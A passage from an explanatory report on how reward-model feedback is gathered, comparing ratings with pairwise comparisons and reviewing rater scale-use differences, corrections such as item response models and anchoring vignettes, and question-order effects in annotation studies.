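However, a bid is a price, not a rating. In earlier experiments by the same psychologists, people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the odds, as did their choices, while their prices depended mainly on the prizes. The gambling results therefore give more reason for caution about dollar amounts, like those Whitfill and Slocum collected, than about seven-point scales. They show that the form of a question can change which features people weigh, but not that this happens when people judge AI responses.

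Ratings and comparisons of AI responses could disagree for several reasons. The responses may be so close in quality that raters' judgments are partly random in both formats. Raters may notice different attributes, such as tone when they compare and errors when they rate. Or the two questions may measure different things, such as helpfulness in one and overall preference in the other. Collecting more labels averages out the random error but not the other two differences.

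### The 2023 result

In the best-known test, Bansal and colleagues used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs, and crowdworkers did the same for 500 pairs. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-scored response as preferred and equal scores as a tie.

| Outcome | Human raters, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
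|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59% of the pairs judged by humans and 58% of those judged by the AI. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures.) Most of the disagreement involved a tie in one format. Among the human-judged pairs for which both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third, compared with the half expected by chance.

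Ties were more common in the ratings than in the comparisons, both for humans (41% against 31%) and for GPT-3.5-Turbo (57% against 47%), which rated most responses 5 or 6. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for each comparison twice, with the responses in both orders, and recorded a tie if its verdict changed, so some of its ties in the comparisons weren't judgments that the responses were equal.

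The human figures also mix the effect of changing the format with the effect of changing the rater, because 13 crowdworkers did the ratings and another 13 did the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured how much people disagree within one format by checking one person's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the table combines several people's answers in each format, which should make them steadier than one person's. Still, changing the format did not obviously cause more disagreement than changing the rater.

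A simple calculation shows how much mismatch random error can produce. Suppose both formats measure exactly the same preference. Each time a rater judges a pair, the perceived gap is the true gap plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than 0.5. Two independent judgments of the same pair would then differ this often:

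| True gap | Different answers | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 16% |
| 1 | 46% | 9% |
| 2 | 13% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The row for a true gap of 0.5 nearly matches the human result. Small gaps are plausible, since each pair contained two answers from the same chatbot to the same instruction. Random error can therefore produce a 59% mismatch without raters holding two sets of preferences, though this doesn't prove that it caused the mismatch here.

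The human scores also suggest that the formats disagree more often on close pairs. The two responses' scores differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats picked the same winner, and by 1.28 when they picked opposite winners. In another test, raters saw both responses side by side but scored each one from 1 to 7. These scores implied a different preference from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. The mismatch was just as large when both sets of answers used the same scale, although seeing the responses together may have changed what raters noticed. With GPT-4 as the judge, the mismatch between ratings and comparisons fell to 50%.

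### What raters said they noticed

Random error doesn't explain every disagreement between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues asked some raters to explain their judgments. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling in 15 to 30 words. Neither response contained a blank, and the second was a rambling story about sharing an orange. Three raters scored the first response 4, 4 and 5. Three others scored the story 2, 1 and 2 and listed the rules it broke. But two of the three people who compared the responses chose the story. One of them explained that it made the task into a riddle, while the other response was boring.

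In another pair, the responses averaged 6.0 and 6.7, but the people comparing them preferred the lower-scoring one two to one. Chance could easily produce that reversal. The researchers also describe a case in which people scored the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one, roughly the opposite of what happened with the story about the orange. These examples suggest that raters sometimes attend to different things in each format, but they don't show a consistent pattern in what matters more in each.

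### Each format favors the model trained on it

Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence of a systematic difference. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

When people compared answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with a reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the gains over plain Alpaca were 5.0 points with the reward model trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons. The reward model trained on comparisons therefore led by 5.9 points when people compared answers but trailed by 0.7 when they rated them.

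The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge and the reward model was a smaller network. The table shows win rates against the same OpenAI model.

| Reward model trained on | Judged by ratings | Judged by comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Ratings converted into pairs | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Comparisons | 42.0% | 47.3% |

Each format favored the model trained on it, so GPT-3.5-Turbo must have weighed something differently in the two formats. Random errors in the training labels can't explain this pattern, because they would not reappear when the judge scored new answers. The training loss doesn't explain it either, because the model in the middle row used the same loss as the one trained on comparisons and still did better when judged by ratings.

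The size of the effect is uncertain. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points. When the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers, each format again favored its own model, but by only 1.0 and 1.3 points. Even so, a developer who tests a reward model in the format that supplied its training data may overestimate how good it is.

### When the same people answer both ways

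In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had the same people answer in both formats. Three to five raters scored each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The difference between the helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. When the overall preference was strong, the helpfulness scores nearly always differed by three or four points.

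Several features of the study made high agreement more likely than in the 2023 test. Raters gave their scores just before they compared the responses, so they could keep the two consistent. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair, which removed outliers. They also measured agreement with a correlation, which depends heavily on pairs with large differences, whereas the 2023 measure counted a pair as a complete mismatch if a rater scored the responses equally but slightly preferred one.

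Ratings and comparisons still diverged on close pairs. Raters consistently preferred one response in nearly half of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The five-point scale may have been too coarse to record the difference. But Wang and colleagues had also told raters to consider formatting and clarity when comparing responses, and to choose the shorter one if everything else was equal. Some of the divergence therefore came from asking about different things, since two responses could deserve the same helpfulness score and still have a clear winner under the comparison rules.

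Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows their scores on RewardBench, whose Safety category includes tests of whether a model scores a refusal of an unsafe request higher than an answer that complies.

| Training labels | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
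| Comparisons without grades | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Comparisons with the grade as a margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Comparisons with the loss scaled by the grade | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Reward models trained on ratings and on graded comparisons had almost the same overall score on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels. Differences of less than a point mean little, because the researchers also used RewardBench to choose the best version of each model.

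The difference is larger in the Safety column, where the model trained on comparisons without grades had an error rate of 9.5%, against 5.4% for the one trained on ratings. Using the grade as a margin removed the gap. This fits the argument that plain comparisons leave out information useful for judging harm. However, the training data contained no unsafe content, so the models had to generalize from ordinary requests.

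Comparisons contributed something the ratings lacked. When the researchers replaced the real comparisons in the last row with pairs derived from the ratings, the overall score was 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. They also fine-tuned a language model directly on each set of pairs. The model scored 38.1% on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, before fine-tuning, 40.4% after fine-tuning on real comparisons, and 32.6% after fine-tuning on converted ratings.

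Some of the advantage may come from filtering. Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs on which raters disagreed most and another 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. This raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Keeping the 10% with the widest disagreement lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. But the filtering also removed many of the close calls on which the formats are most likely to conflict, and the researchers excluded verdicts that neither response was valid.

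### When a tie is the right answer

Most of the later evidence on how the formats differ comes from AI judges. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, irrelevant features flipped direct comparisons about four times as often as they flipped preferences based on scores. An AI model added these features by rewriting the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the factual content unchanged, including any errors. All three features had almost the same effect, and judges with about 70 billion parameters were hardly more resistant than those with three billion.

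Tripathi and colleagues tested whether scores look stable only because a coarse scale rarely separates similar responses. They used responses that broke one, two or three formatting instructions, each paired with a response that followed them all. Before the researchers altered the tone, both scores and comparisons usually identified the better response. When they made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of scores barely changed. The scores therefore reflected real errors, at least for rules that a program can check. A confident tone might not have the same effect when judges assess harm.

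In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about comparisons. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses both by comparing them and by scoring each response from 0 to 100. Scores tied in 59.8% of these pairs and comparisons in 3.9%. In a larger test with the same scale, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. In 3,662 of the 7,000 pairs, the scores tied but a separate reference label favored one response. GPT-5's comparisons picked a winner in 97.9% of these and were right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, so by comparing responses the judge could detect even large differences that didn't show up in its scores.

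These results are compatible because the correct answer differed between the experiments. Tripathi and colleagues built some of their pairs to be equally good, so the frequent ties were correct and picking a winner was a mistake. In Landesberg's pairs, one response was usually better, so ties lost information. A judge that readily picks a winner will find more real differences but also report more false ones. Landesberg's overall comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the pairwise format, since 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. The advantage was also less consistent when the judge had to find the best of four responses with a limited number of calls.

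Landesberg's larger test also shows how much ratings depend on the prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for the other 26%. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 once differences between prompts were removed. A judge can therefore be fairly good at recognizing which prompts received poor answers and still be bad at choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

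### How much of the conflict remains

*TrustJudge* compared the formats again on about 10,800 pairs of answers from various language models. Scores on a five-point scale conflicted with comparisons in 23.3% of pairs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for a small Llama model. The 2023 study counted ties the same way but found far higher rates. One likely reason is that the *TrustJudge* researchers balanced their data across score levels, so fewer pairs would have been close in quality than in a collection of answers from one chatbot.

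Using a 100-point scale and an average weighted by the judge's probabilities reduced the conflict rate further, to 14.9% for the larger Llama model and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Coarse scoring therefore accounts for some of the mismatch, but most of it remained. Training a judge to reason didn't necessarily help. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a conflict rate of 29.7%, compared with 58.8% for a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suspect that heavy training on mathematics had damaged this version's ability to judge.

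Comparisons can also conflict with one another. *TrustJudge* found contradictions among GPT-4o's verdicts in 11.7% of sets of four responses. Most contradictions across the judges involved ties, such as A tying with B and B tying with C but A beating C. A judge would produce this pattern if it missed small differences but detected them once they added up.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) suggests that contradictions on close pairs shouldn't count heavily against a judge. AI models judged which of two texts was easier for students to understand, using texts that teachers had already compared in the same way. When the two texts swapped places, the models changed their verdicts mostly on close pairs. A model's consistency on clearly different pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched the teachers' ranking. For close pairs, the correlation was 0.25 and could easily be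 due to chance.

There is less recent evidence from people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality using both comparisons and ratings. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 when based on comparisons, and between 0.71 and 0.87 when based on ratings. This gives comparisons a modest advantage, the opposite of what Dsouza and Kovatchev found for chatbot responses.

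Random error and coarse scales on close pairs best explain why the mismatch between ratings and comparisons is so large. They account for the many ties, the smaller score gaps on pairs with opposite winners and the lower conflict rates in more varied data, but not for the advantage each format gave the reward model trained on it or the influence of an assertive tone in comparisons. Those two results fit with judges noticing different attributes in each format. The claim that the formats measure different things is most convincing where the questions differed, as with helpfulness and overall preference in HelpSteer2-Preference, or where ratings reflect differences between prompts.

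More raters per pair will reduce random error, and finer scales will recover some small differences. Neither will stop raters from missing a mistake because the answer sounds confident. That problem calls for clearer criteria or separate scores for each attribute. A 59% mismatch on similar answers is also weak evidence about whether people would disagree over a lethal response and a safe one, because random error rarely reverses such a clear difference.

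A cleaner experiment would have the same people judge the same pairs twice in each format, with enough time between sessions for them to forget their answers. Even within one format, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same response again only 68% of the time. Disagreement between formats could be attributed to the change of question only if it exceeded the disagreement within a format, and none of the human studies here made that comparison.

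## When raters use the same scale differently

Raters who perceive the same harm may still score it differently, which is called scale-use heterogeneity. This is mainly a problem for ratings, because a rater's general leniency cancels out when they compare two responses. A set of ratings usually mixes scores from many people, so the reward model also learns their scoring habits.

### How scoring habits reach the reward model

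The five raters in this table would all agree on which responses are more harmful, but they use the scale differently. The scale runs from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), so a lenient rater gives low numbers.

| Rater | Polite reply | Rude reply | Risky medical advice | Lethal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strict | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Avoids the ends | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
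| Prefers the ends | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses a narrow range | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the lenient rater scores only the lethal advice (a 2) and the strict rater scores only the rude reply (a 3), the reward model learns that rudeness is worse. If each response goes at random to one of these two raters, this happens a quarter of the time.

If raters are assigned at random, more data solves this particular problem. Over many similar responses, lethal advice averages 3 and rude replies average 1.5. But a developer might send medical prompts to doctors, who happen to be lenient. If lenient raters score 90% of the lethal advice and strict raters score 90% of the rude replies, lethal advice averages 2.2 and rude replies average 2.7. Collecting more ratings in the same way won't correct the order.

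Rating habits also affect how much each rater's opinion counts. Suppose a rater who prefers the ends of the scale gives response X a 4 and response Y a 0, while two raters who avoid the ends give X a 1 and Y a 2. Two of the three consider Y more harmful, but X has the higher average, 2 against 1.3. A rater who uses a narrow range has less influence on the average and also records fewer distinctions between responses. Similarly, the strict rater gives a 4 to both the risky and the lethal advice, and no later correction of the scores can recover the difference.

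Trained raters also differ in how they use a scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analyzed the scores that 15 people gave news summaries for OpenAI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict raters also tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

### Perceived severity and the score

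Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, split a safety rating into two steps. An item i has a true severity Vᵢ, and rater j perceives it through a personal function f:

perceived severity = fⱼ(Vᵢ)

The rater then turns this perception into a score. The probability of giving at least a score of k is:

P(score ≥ k) = Mⱼₖ(perceived severity)

A rater's response function, M, relates the severity they perceive to the rating they give, and it never falls as perceived severity rises. Two raters who perceive the same severity can have different response functions. For example, one might have an 80% chance of giving at least a 3, while the other has a 20% chance. Raters can also have the same response function but perceive different harms.

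Only the scores are visible, so f and M can't be estimated separately without further assumptions. Mishra and colleagues instead measured how well scores track a reference, which is a separate verdict of safe or unsafe on each item. Their first metric, the weighted recall area (WRA), measures how well a rater separates unsafe items from safe ones:

WRA = sum over all scores s of P(score < s, given safe) × P(score = s, given unsafe)

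This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

The second metric, the monotonic precision area (MPA), measures whether each step up the scale means more danger. Let p(s) be the share of items with score s that the reference calls unsafe. For each score, the metric compares that share with the highest share reached so far at lower scores:

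Y(s) = sum over i from 0 to s − 1 of [p(s) − max(p(0), …, p(i))]

The MPA is the sum of Y(s) over all scores divided by the largest possible sum, which is 6 on a 0–4 scale. Negative results count as zero. Mishra and colleagues combine the two metrics with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

The difference is easiest to see with two invented groups that each score 100 unsafe and 100 safe items:

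| Score | Group A: unsafe / safe items | Group A: share unsafe | Group B: unsafe / safe items | Group B: share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 35 | 13% | 5 / 50 | 9% |
| 1 | 10 / 30 | 25% | 20 / 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 / 20 | 50% | 15 / 15 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 / 10 | 75% | 10 / 20 | 33% |
| 4 | 35 / 5 | 88% | 50 / 5 | 91% |

Groups A and B have nearly the same WRA (0.75 and 0.74), but their MPAs are 0.67 and 0.32. The items group B rated 0 are mostly safe and those it rated 4 are mostly unsafe, but those it rated 3 are less often unsafe than those it rated 1. A reward model fitted to group B's ratings would therefore learn that the items rated 3 are less safe than the items rated 1, which is the reverse of the actual order.

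A low MPA doesn't always mean a rater perceives harm differently. Someone who gave every safe item a 0 and every unsafe item a 4 would have a perfect WRA but an MPA of only 0.17, because MPA is also higher when a rater uses the whole scale. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend checking which scores a rater uses before interpreting a low value.

### Experts and crowds as the reference

The first of their two datasets contains AI-generated images, each with the prompt that produced it. Five experts following written guidelines judged each item safe or unsafe, and crowdworkers scored it from 0 to 4. The researchers divided the crowdworkers into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and took the most common score within each group.

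When compared with the experts, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA and a WRA similar to that of other groups. They separated broad levels of harm about as well as everyone else, but their finer distinctions didn't track the experts' judgments.

The researchers then built a second reference from the crowd's own scores, each time leaving out the group being evaluated. The Black groups now had the lowest values on both metrics, although neither the images nor the groups' scores had changed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgment may miss harms that historically marginalized groups perceive, and that the experts' guidelines may cover those harms better. A low value therefore shows a mismatch with a particular reference, but doesn't establish that a group uses the scale badly.

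The pattern also depends on the kind of harm. This table shows the MPA for each ethnic group, with the experts as the reference:

| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters were furthest from the experts on sexual content but among the closest on violence and bias. The kind of harm mattered more than the group, since every group's finer steps on the scale tracked the experts' judgments most closely on sexual content and least closely on bias. A single correction for each group would miss these differences between kinds of harm.

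The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments that crowdworkers scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. It had no expert verdicts, so the reference came from the other crowdworkers. LGBTQ+ groups and groups who considered religion important had lower MPA. Crowdworkers aged 18 to 24 tracked the reference best, possibly because they knew the slang on the websites where the comments appeared.

Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups. They suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group, then inspecting the items behind any unusual pattern before training a reward model. But if experts supply the reference, choosing raters this way selects the members of each group who agree most with experts, which could remove some of the diversity the developer wanted. The study didn't train a reward model, so the effect of this selection on learned rewards is untested.

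### Standardizing each rater's scores

The simplest correction puts every rater on the same average and spread:

corrected score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

With the four scores in the first table, the lenient rater's 2 for lethal advice becomes 1.5 and the strict rater's 3 for a rude reply becomes 0, so the lethal advice now correctly scores higher.

Correcting the scores works if raters saw a similar mix of responses and differ only in the level and spread of their scores. If every response a rater saw was lethal, that rater's corrected scores would still average zero, as they would for a harmless batch. Whitfill and Slocum's adjusted dollar amounts have a similar limitation.

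Raters' habits can also be more complicated than shifting or stretching the scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers raters whose scores may be distorted in arbitrary, unknown ways. It describes the common response of keeping only each rater's ranking and discarding the scores themselves.

### Item response models

Another approach comes from educational testing, where statisticians need to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the examiner. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to 50,070 social media comments. Their 11,143 raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanizing or violent. The model is:

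log(P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness a question requires, α is the rater's leniency, and τₖ is the additional hatefulness needed to move from one answer to the next. (The papers call α "severity", but this report uses that word for the seriousness of a harm.) Suppose θ − δ − τₖ is 1. A rater with a leniency of 1 then chooses the higher of the two neighboring answers 50% of the time, and a rater with a leniency of −1 chooses it 88% of the time.

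The model can distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to see many hateful comments only if raters judge some of the same material. Kennedy and colleagues gave each person 20 new comments and six from a shared reference set that ranged from supportive to genocidal, and they sent each new comment to four raters. These overlaps linked all the raters, so someone with an unusually hateful batch wouldn't automatically appear strict, as can happen with standardized scores.

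Raters don't have to agree under this model, because it accounts for differences in leniency, but each rater must be consistent. The leniency estimates had a reliability of 94%, where 100% would mean no measurement error. Kennedy and colleagues then trained neural networks to predict the corrected hate scores from the text. The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with those scores, but this doesn't show that the corrected scores are better training targets than raw averages.

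Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a similar model to correct the ratings of OpenAI's summaries. In the raw averages, the best AI system was one trained on human-written examples. After correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of even the human-written summaries. They conclude that strict raters had lowered these two systems' raw averages.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Most raters scored summaries from all 19 sources for each article they judged, so a lenient rater should have raised all the averages by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source, and the models' zero points may not match. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

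The basic model's main assumption is that a rater is equally lenient about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this for nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using Kennedy and colleagues' comments and questions. All nine reported signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human. But their leniency also varied by question, deviating significantly in 30 of 90 combinations of model and question. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall leniency predicted, and were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide.

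Leniency also depended on whom a comment targeted, with significant deviations in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. Subtracting one fixed number per model would leave these differences in the data.

High agreement between judges doesn't rule out such problems. On the question about violence, the AI models' agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. But the estimated thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so some of the middle answers didn't work as separate steps.

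### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers often face the same problem when comparing countries. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and nothing comparable had happened in China.

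Respondents also used the same five answers to rate fictional people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and believes that nobody in the government cares. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. When the researchers recorded each respondent's self-rating relative to their ratings of the vignettes, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

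The recoding needs no statistical model. With two vignettes, an answer gets position 1 if it is below the rater's score for the first, 2 if it equals that score, 3 if it falls between the two scores, 4 if it equals the second and 5 if it is above the second. For harm ratings, the rude reply and the risky medical advice in the first table could serve as the vignettes. The lenient rater's 2 for lethal advice is above that rater's scores for both vignettes, so it gets position 5. The strict rater's 3 for another rude reply equals that rater's score for the first vignette, so it gets position 2. The strict rater's 4 for lethal advice gets only position 4, because it equals the same rater's score for the risky advice.

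The method assumes that each rater uses the scale the same way for the fixed examples as for everything else, and that all raters perceive the same level of harm in each example, apart from random error. The second assumption may be false if raters rank the examples differently. A version with a statistical model requires only some raters to judge the examples, but it predicts each rater's thresholds from characteristics such as age or country. Two raters with the same characteristics would get the same correction even if they used the scale differently.

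In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in scale use, some general and some specific to a topic. These differences were correlated with demographics, so a gap between two groups' average ratings may partly reflect how the groups use the scale. Calibration questions are harder to write for ratings of harm, because few cases have an objective answer.

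### Rescaling by written explanations

Raters can also explain their scores. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, had crowdworkers judge whether AI answers to questions about an article were complete, missing minor or major information, or missing everything. Five people judged each answer and wrote explanations. GPT-4 then used a rubric to turn each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100. The rubric deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details, depending on how much they mattered.

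On 145 judgments, GPT-4's scores differed from those of three experts using the same rubric by an average of 8.1 points. Without the rubric, the average error was 12.9 points. Giving every judgment the average rubric-based score for its label produced an error of 8.4, almost as low as using the individual explanations, so most of the improvement came from better spacing between the labels. The explanations also helped order answers within the "missing minor" category, where GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.45 with the experts'.

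Agreement between crowdworkers barely changed, from 0.33 before rescaling to 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues consider this a good result because they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion. But their measure compares only how two people order the answers, so removing a rater's leniency wouldn't affect it. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in scale use the method removed.

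The method assumes that raters write down the reasons behind their scores and that the rubric gives those reasons the right weight. Suppose two raters both write that a response could kill a dog, but one considers this far more serious. The rubric would bring their scores together and remove a real disagreement.

### Habit or real disagreement?

Each of the other corrections carries the same risk:

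| Correction | Main assumption | Real disagreement it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Standardizing by rater | Raters saw similar mixes of responses and perceived similar harm overall | One rater considers most of the dataset harmful |
| Basic item response model | One leniency value fits everything a rater judges | One rater takes every harm more seriously |
| Anchoring vignettes | Everyone perceives the fixed examples alike | Raters disagree about the examples themselves |
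| Rescaling by explanations | The explanation is complete and the rubric weighs it correctly | Raters disagree about how much a fault matters |

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence explain the difference.

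Black raters' higher harm scores on this conversation probably don't reflect a general habit of calling things unsafe. Across the full dataset of 1,340 conversations, safety ratings didn't clearly differ by race or ethnicity alone after adjusting for other characteristics. The gap is therefore better evidence that these raters saw this particular harm differently, although the groups were small and the researchers chose the example to illustrate disagreement. In a dataset full of similar conversations, the higher scores would look like strictness, and standardizing the ratings would remove them.

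Homan and colleagues' models give each rater a separate overall level, and some versions also let each rater respond differently to the severity of a conversation. This addition slightly improved the models' predictive fit, which suggests that raters differ in more than their overall level.

Shared items can help to tell habit from disagreement, because they show whether a rater's scores differ from other people's everywhere or only on certain topics:

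| Rater | Insult | Drug dose for a pet | Racist joke | Self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| P | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Rater P scores every item one point above the typical score, so subtracting one point from P's scores removes the difference. Rater Q differs only on the racist joke, scoring it two points above typical. Subtracting Q's average difference of half a point would make Q look lenient on the other three items and still leave the joke 1.5 points above typical. If Q, or others with a similar background, also score other racist jokes higher, the difference probably reflects a real view. A single high score could be a slip, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

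P's scores are harder to interpret because P may prefer high numbers or may take all four harms more seriously, and the scores would be the same either way. More shared items about disputed harms wouldn't settle the question, but items that everyone agrees are harmless might help. If P gives a soup recipe a 1 and explains that there is nothing wrong with it, the extra point comes from a habit of scoring high. The developer would still have to assume that the same habit adds a point to P's scores for serious harms.

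These checks work only if the shared items cover the whole scale and include several examples of each topic on which raters may disagree. Kennedy and colleagues' six reference comments per person were enough to link the raters, but six can't show how one person responds to each of a dozen target groups. Developers could give each rater more shared items or pool the answers of people with similar backgrounds, though pooling may hide differences within a group.

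The dataset must also record who gave each rating. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) distinguishes how readily a rater chooses several emotion labels from where that rater draws the boundaries between neighboring emotions, which can't be done without rater identifiers. Missing answers also need a separate code. One rater in the study supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of that person's apparent disagreement with others came from the missing labels. Developers can't run these checks on a reward-model dataset that has one score per response and no rater identifiers.

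## How anchors, question wording and the rater's state change the answer

Corrections for scale use assume that each rater has a fairly steady view of a response and scores it in a fairly steady way. But one person can score the same response differently depending on the wording of the question, the preceding items and how tired they are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in preference datasets don't reflect a settled preference, because people often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the questionnaire helps create the values that the reward model learns.

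### How the effects work

| Effect | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An earlier item, score or example becomes the reference point | A rude reply seems mild after several death threats |
| Order | An earlier question changes what the rater has in mind for the next one | A rater who has just called a tweet offensive sees less need to call it hateful |
| Framing | Different wording of the same content draws attention to different things | "90% survive" sounds better than "10% die" |
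| Fatigue | Effort falls, and the rater settles for the first acceptable answer | A rater stops reading long responses to the end |

Anchoring can pull a score toward the previous one or push it away. A rater quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several very subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise.

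Showing each rater the items in a different random order spreads the effect across items but doesn't remove it. Suppose raters move every score a fifth of the way toward their previous score, and scores average 2 out of 5. Over many random orders, a lethal response that would get a 5 on its own averages 4.4 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2), and a rude one that would get a 3 averages 2.8. The two stay in the right order, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. In a comparison, the effect cancels out if the earlier item shifts both responses equally, but fatigue or a misleading question can still distort the answer.

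### Five versions of a hate-speech task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five versions of one task. Each worker labeled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All versions used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and three workers labeled each tweet in each version.

| Version | Offensive | Hate speech |
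|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. One plausible reason is that leaving a box empty takes no effort, while a separate question requires a yes or no. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen version is the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. In three of the four comparisons of question order, workers applied a label less often when its question came second.

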